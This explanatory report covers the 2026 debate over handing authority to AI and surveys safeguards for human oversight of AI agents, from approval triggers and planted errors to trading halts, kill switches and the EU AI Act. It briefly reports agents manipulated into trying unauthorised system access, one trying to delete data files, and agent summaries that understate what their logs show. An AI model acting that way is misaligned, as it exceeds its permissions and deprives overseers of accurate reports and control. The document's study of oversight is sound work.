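AI companies began arguing publicly about this in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. She reported for Axios that some employees there believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI that far surpasses people). She also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

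Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball told Axios that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

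Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and considers the second desirable in many cases, but he would slow or stop it in others, such as if AI began to develop its own successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

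*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The criticism has some force, and applies to Anthropic's products too, since all of these companies sell AI that takes over more and more complex work.

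Amodei, Wang and Altman all publicly reject government by AI. They differ more over which tasks to delegate and how firmly they state their views. But the gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens when people delegate enough tasks. A council might ask an AI agent to analyse its training course, draft the options for next year, and then write the briefing that councillors read before they vote. The council would have delegated only tasks and kept every formal power, but the councillors may no longer know which options the agent left out.

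## Which safeguards keep people in control, and how well they work

A council that uses an AI agent could ask officials to write down their own view before they read the agent's output. It could also have staff do some analyses by hand, so that somebody can still tell when the agent has left something out. Investors and exchanges could, for example, limit what an agent can do when nobody is monitoring it. Researchers have measured the effects of only some of these safeguards.

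### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to prevent this by making people think before or while they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 participants, who chose ingredients to swap in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or wait for it to appear.

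These participants overrelied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the people most inclined to accept an answer unchecked may benefit least. A company that adds such a delay to its product could lose customers to one that doesn't.

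Tests with language models are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with conventional resources or with a language model. Of those using the model, some saw its opinion first and others gave their own first. Average accuracy was 85% when the model went first, 82% when the clinician did and 75% without the model. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives no evidence that deciding first made the clinicians more accurate. The model also made few errors on these cases, which left little for an independent first opinion to catch.

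Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions alone, see a language model's advice and then answer again. The researchers tried adding a warning, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, or giving the reasoning without the answer. These changes reduced overreliance, so answering alone first had not eliminated it. But they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model, because that also requires accepting its good advice.

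A delay can reduce overreliance and still lower accuracy. The analyst who faced 100 questions with an AI that got 80 of them right accepted 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and scored 80. If a delay made her more sceptical, she might accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She would then accept wrong answers on four questions she would have got right alone, instead of six, but her score would fall to 78. With these numbers, the delay improves her score only if the AI is right on fewer than two-thirds of the questions. The delay would be more useful if it applied only where the AI was likely to be wrong and she was able to notice.

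Yang and Ma (2026) point out in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that existing designs rely on people recognising when they are outside their expertise, but an economist may feel comfortable with a medical question because it involves statistics. Their system instead uses a profile of what the person knows to decide when to intervene, for example by disclosing more of the model's uncertainty.

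The test of the system used exam questions and two invented user profiles. For an expert in language technology, the system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. For a literature professor, it intervened on all 30 computing questions but only 22 of the 30 medical and legal ones, although the profile listed those subjects as weak too. The system can evidently target its interventions, though imperfectly. The test had no human users, so it is unknown whether the interventions would improve people's decisions.

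### Showing sources or giving hints

A tool can also make its answer easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, users of the Los Angeles court assistant caught most of its mistakes when it quoted the relevant passages.

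Checking an AI tool's sources takes time, and many people don't open them. The sources also don't reveal relevant papers that the tool missed. A record of its searches can help a biologist notice that it never searched for a drug's older name and ask it to try again, but only if she knows that the older name exists.

For an agent that takes many steps, the record must cover the steps as well as the result. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global body that sets standards for finance, published draft guidance on AI that suggested firms log what agents do, so that people can follow their actions at the time or examine them afterwards. The FSB also suggested that firms consider a more explainable tool, even one that performs worse, if they can't otherwise bring the risk within acceptable limits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with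 the raw log, since the two can differ. That comparison would have exposed the repeated training runs that Epoch's models barely mentioned, but someone has to read the log or write software to do it.

Tools can also give hints instead of answers. The guided tutor in the school experiment did this and avoided the plain chatbot's harm to learning. Hints suit people who are trying to learn, but they are of little use to an official who needs a finished report by noon.

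### Choosing which actions need approval

Having a person approve every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, as Breeden said in her June speech, and frequent requests cause approval fatigue. Someone therefore has to decide which actions a person should see.

People can approve rules instead of individual actions. The FSB draft describes a large bank, processing millions of payments a day, that uses an AI agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, by the bank's account, helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year. The team can give each proposed rule far more attention than anyone could give each payment. But the draft doesn't report how many rules the team rejected, so the case is stronger evidence for the usefulness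 of the agent than for that of the team's review.

Another safeguard is to require approval only when an action looks risky. If the council's agents produce 180 requests a day and a trigger sends one in ten to an official, she reviews 18 and can spend ten times as long on each. The safeguard then depends as much on the trigger as on the official. If the trigger classes the exclusion of 80 course dropouts as routine data cleaning, she never sees the decision that changes the result.

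Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, and using software for checks that need no judgement. They also recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work. These proposals draw on earlier research into automation, but the paper doesn't test them on AI agents.

Approval also does nothing about actions for which an agent never asks permission. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software carries out. An agent can propose deleting a file, but fixed code decides whether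 it has permission. This works even when the reviewer is tired, but someone has to anticipate which actions to forbid. In the social science experiment by Zhu and colleagues, fixed code helped at least as much as human approval.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the AI's output. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors could take a break, switch tasks or retrain.

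Planted errors would also help with a problem the council had after it bought a better tool. Its reviewer caught so few errors that she could hardly tell whether the tool was getting worse. If planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones:

real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose the council plants five errors in each of 100 reports. The reviewer catches 20 of the 500 planted errors, or 4%, along with eight real ones. Dividing 8 by 0.04 gives about 200 real errors, or two per report. She missed most of them, but the council now has an estimate of the total, although it is rough because she caught only eight.

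Planting errors to test reviewers fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, because the council will then think its reviewers are better than they are. The council also has to remove every planted error before publication. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any monitoring of reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may start focusing on scoring well on whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows the council plants wrong figures may look for those and stop asking whether the method behind the figures makes sense.

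### Scheduled work without AI

Regularly practising a task without AI is meant to keep people able to do it and to judge whether an AI has done it well. Aviation has the best-known precedent. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automated flight systems doesn't reinforce pilots' manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload is low.

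The alert is advice, and it doesn't establish how much practice is enough. It may also target the wrong skill, if thinking skills such as navigation fade faster than manual ones. A pilot who flies by hand while a computer shows the route gets little practice at working out where the plane is. Similarly, an analyst who writes her own code but lets an AI choose the method doesn't practise choosing methods, which is the more important skill.

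No published trial appears to have tested scheduled unaided work as a remedy for deskilling among office workers or doctors who use AI. The Polish colonoscopy study is a discouraging sign, because its doctors already worked without AI on some days and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. But the unaided days weren't training, and the doctors may not have been told what they had missed. Practice might work better with feedback, for instance if an analyst completes a report without AI and then compares it with the AI's version.

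The lost output is easier to estimate. Suppose the invented firm from year six has its ten analysts write one report in ten by hand. An experienced analyst, who can write ten reports a month with AI or five without, would then write about 9.1. A graduate, who can write ten with AI but only two without, would write about 7.1. With six experienced analysts and four graduates, the firm would write about 83 reports a month instead of 100. The graduates lose the most output and probably need the practice most, so a firm that cares mainly about this month's reports has a reason to excuse them.

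### Limits and checks on trades

A limit on what an agent can trade still works while its owner is asleep and can't approve orders, but it has to apply to the right quantity. The investor's $200 limit applied to each trade, so her overnight agent could repeat its mistaken sale. A daily cap of $200 would have stopped it after the first sale.

Brokers' pre-trade risk checks work in much the same way. Before an order reaches the market, software compares its size with a limit, adds it to the customer's other orders and blocks it if the total is too high. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It can still fail if nobody connects the limit to the software that sends orders, as happened at Knight Capital. A limit can also block a good trade, and someone who keeps running into it may raise it until it has no effect.

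These controls apply to one customer or one firm at a time. If thousands of agents misread one old article and sell, each small sale can pass every check even though together the sales push the price down. Stopping them requires a control that responds to the market price.

### How trading halts work

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

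Individual shares have their own price limits, which move with the recent price. If a share stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger the market-wide halt then in force, and regulators tightened the rules afterwards.

A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling and buyers time to return, as the brief pause in E-Mini trading may have done in 2010. But a halt also stops people who need to sell, and the prospect of one can make them sell earlier. Suppose a fund must raise $10 million in cash today and the market is already down 6%. If it waits, a halt might prevent it from selling, so it sells now. Other funds do the same, and their sales push the market towards the 7% fall that triggers a halt, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

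In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a mathematical model to study a rule that halts trading when the price reaches a limit. In the model, as the price approaches the limit, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the limit than it would be without the rule.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, the market hit the 5% limit, reopened and fell to the 7% limit within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. The two limits were unusually close together, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. The market was also falling for other reasons, so it's unclear from these two days how much the rule added to the falls.

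US trading halts in March 2020 went better. Trading stopped four times as the pandemic spread, but the market never fell 13% during trading hours, which would have triggered a second halt on the same day. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped calm trading. The group couldn't observe the same days without a halt, so it had limited evidence that the halts caused the calm. The exchanges were also assessing a system they ran.

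No one has seen how a market full of language-model agents would respond to a trading halt. The agents could predict that a halt was close and sell sooner than people would. If they had all been trading on the same false story, a 15-minute halt would help only if someone corrected the story and the agents took the correction into account. Otherwise, they could place the same orders when the market reopened.

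### Kill switches

A trading firm's kill switch cancels its outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Staff can use it before they know what has gone wrong, which would have helped those at Knight. But someone has to be willing to use it, and stopping everything can leave the firm with half of a transaction, such as shares it has bought without the matching sale meant to protect it from a fall in price.

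Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She suggested exploring the idea in simulations but did not propose introducing them.

In February, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium asked whether a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system might also stop something vital, for example by impeding payments across the financial system. They also discussed whether AI agents might act too fast for the usual process of alerting a manager, who then decides whether to intervene. An automatic switch avoids that delay, but nobody can first weigh the harm of stopping the system against the harm of letting it run.

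Switching off an AI system may not stop what it has started. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, points out that trading systems have backups that keep them running when a data centre fails. If someone takes one data centre offline, the work may move to another. Queued tasks may still run, and so may actions an agent has started in other software.

An alternative is to cut off the agent's money. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) argues that authorities could use payment networks as a kill switch, since an agent that can't pay can do much less. Banks and card networks already block transactions to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules. This control is weaker against an agent that does harm without spending money, for example by spreading a false story about a company.

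In June, members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested preparing for failures by wargaming, or rehearsing how a system might go wrong. One of its groups also proposed deciding beforehand which signs would reveal a failure, what evidence staff would need to diagnose it and which controls would contain it. No one has yet measured how these steps affect AI agents, but a rehearsal would at least show a firm whether its switch works and who has the authority to use it.

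### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

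These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the tools that people use for searching, trading and analysis fall outside Article 14, because its duties depend on what a system is for. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and helping judges research the law, but not searching the literature for a biologist or trading shares for their owner. An AI that decided which unemployed people could receive benefits would count as high-risk, but one that analysed whether a council's training course worked probably wouldn't. Separate EU rules on algorithmic trading already require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at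 once.

Even where Article 14 applies, it can guarantee only that an overseer has the means to intervene. An official who can reject an AI's recommendations may still approve all of them. The FSB draft lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can undermine oversight.

In the United States, the market access rule that Knight broke relies on automatic controls instead of a person's judgement about each trade. The broker must keep these under its direct control and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. For AI, the brokerage regulator FINRA has mostly offered suggestions. The law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), advises brokers to consider suitable oversight for generative AI and AI agents.

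The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026, after consulting on the June draft. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and recommended clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for oversight because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to question odd instructions.

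DIGIT reports that the guidance lists deskilling as a risk and that its 12 recommended practices are voluntary. Firms can adapt them to their size and the risks they face. This lets small firms skip controls they don't need, but it also leaves each firm to decide which of its AI agents' actions are risky enough to show to a person.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main weakness |
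|---|---|---|
| Deciding first or delaying the answer | Reduces overreliance in experiments, with no clear gain in accuracy | Users dislike it and may reject good advice |
| Showing sources and search steps | Sources help people reject some wrong answers | Many people don't open them, and omissions can stay hidden |
| Hints in place of answers | Avoided a chatbot's harm to learning in one school experiment | Little use to someone who needs finished work |
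| Approval for risky actions | Approval stopped some bad studies in one experiment; risk triggers are largely untested | The trigger may miss the decision that matters |
| Planted errors | Long used in airport screening, little tested on AI-written analyses | They may be easier to spot than real errors |
| Scheduled unaided work | Aviation advice, but no trial as a remedy for AI deskilling | Lost output, and practice of the wrong skill |
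| Trade limits and pre-trade checks | Block oversized orders if properly connected | Many small orders can pass together |
| Trading halts | Seemed to calm US markets in 2020, failed in China in 2016 | Selling can speed up as a halt nears |
| Kill switches | No published test on AI agents in a real market | May stop vital functions, or fail to stop the agent |
| Legal duties of oversight | Article 14's high-risk duties are not yet in force | Most search, trading and analysis tools fall outside them |
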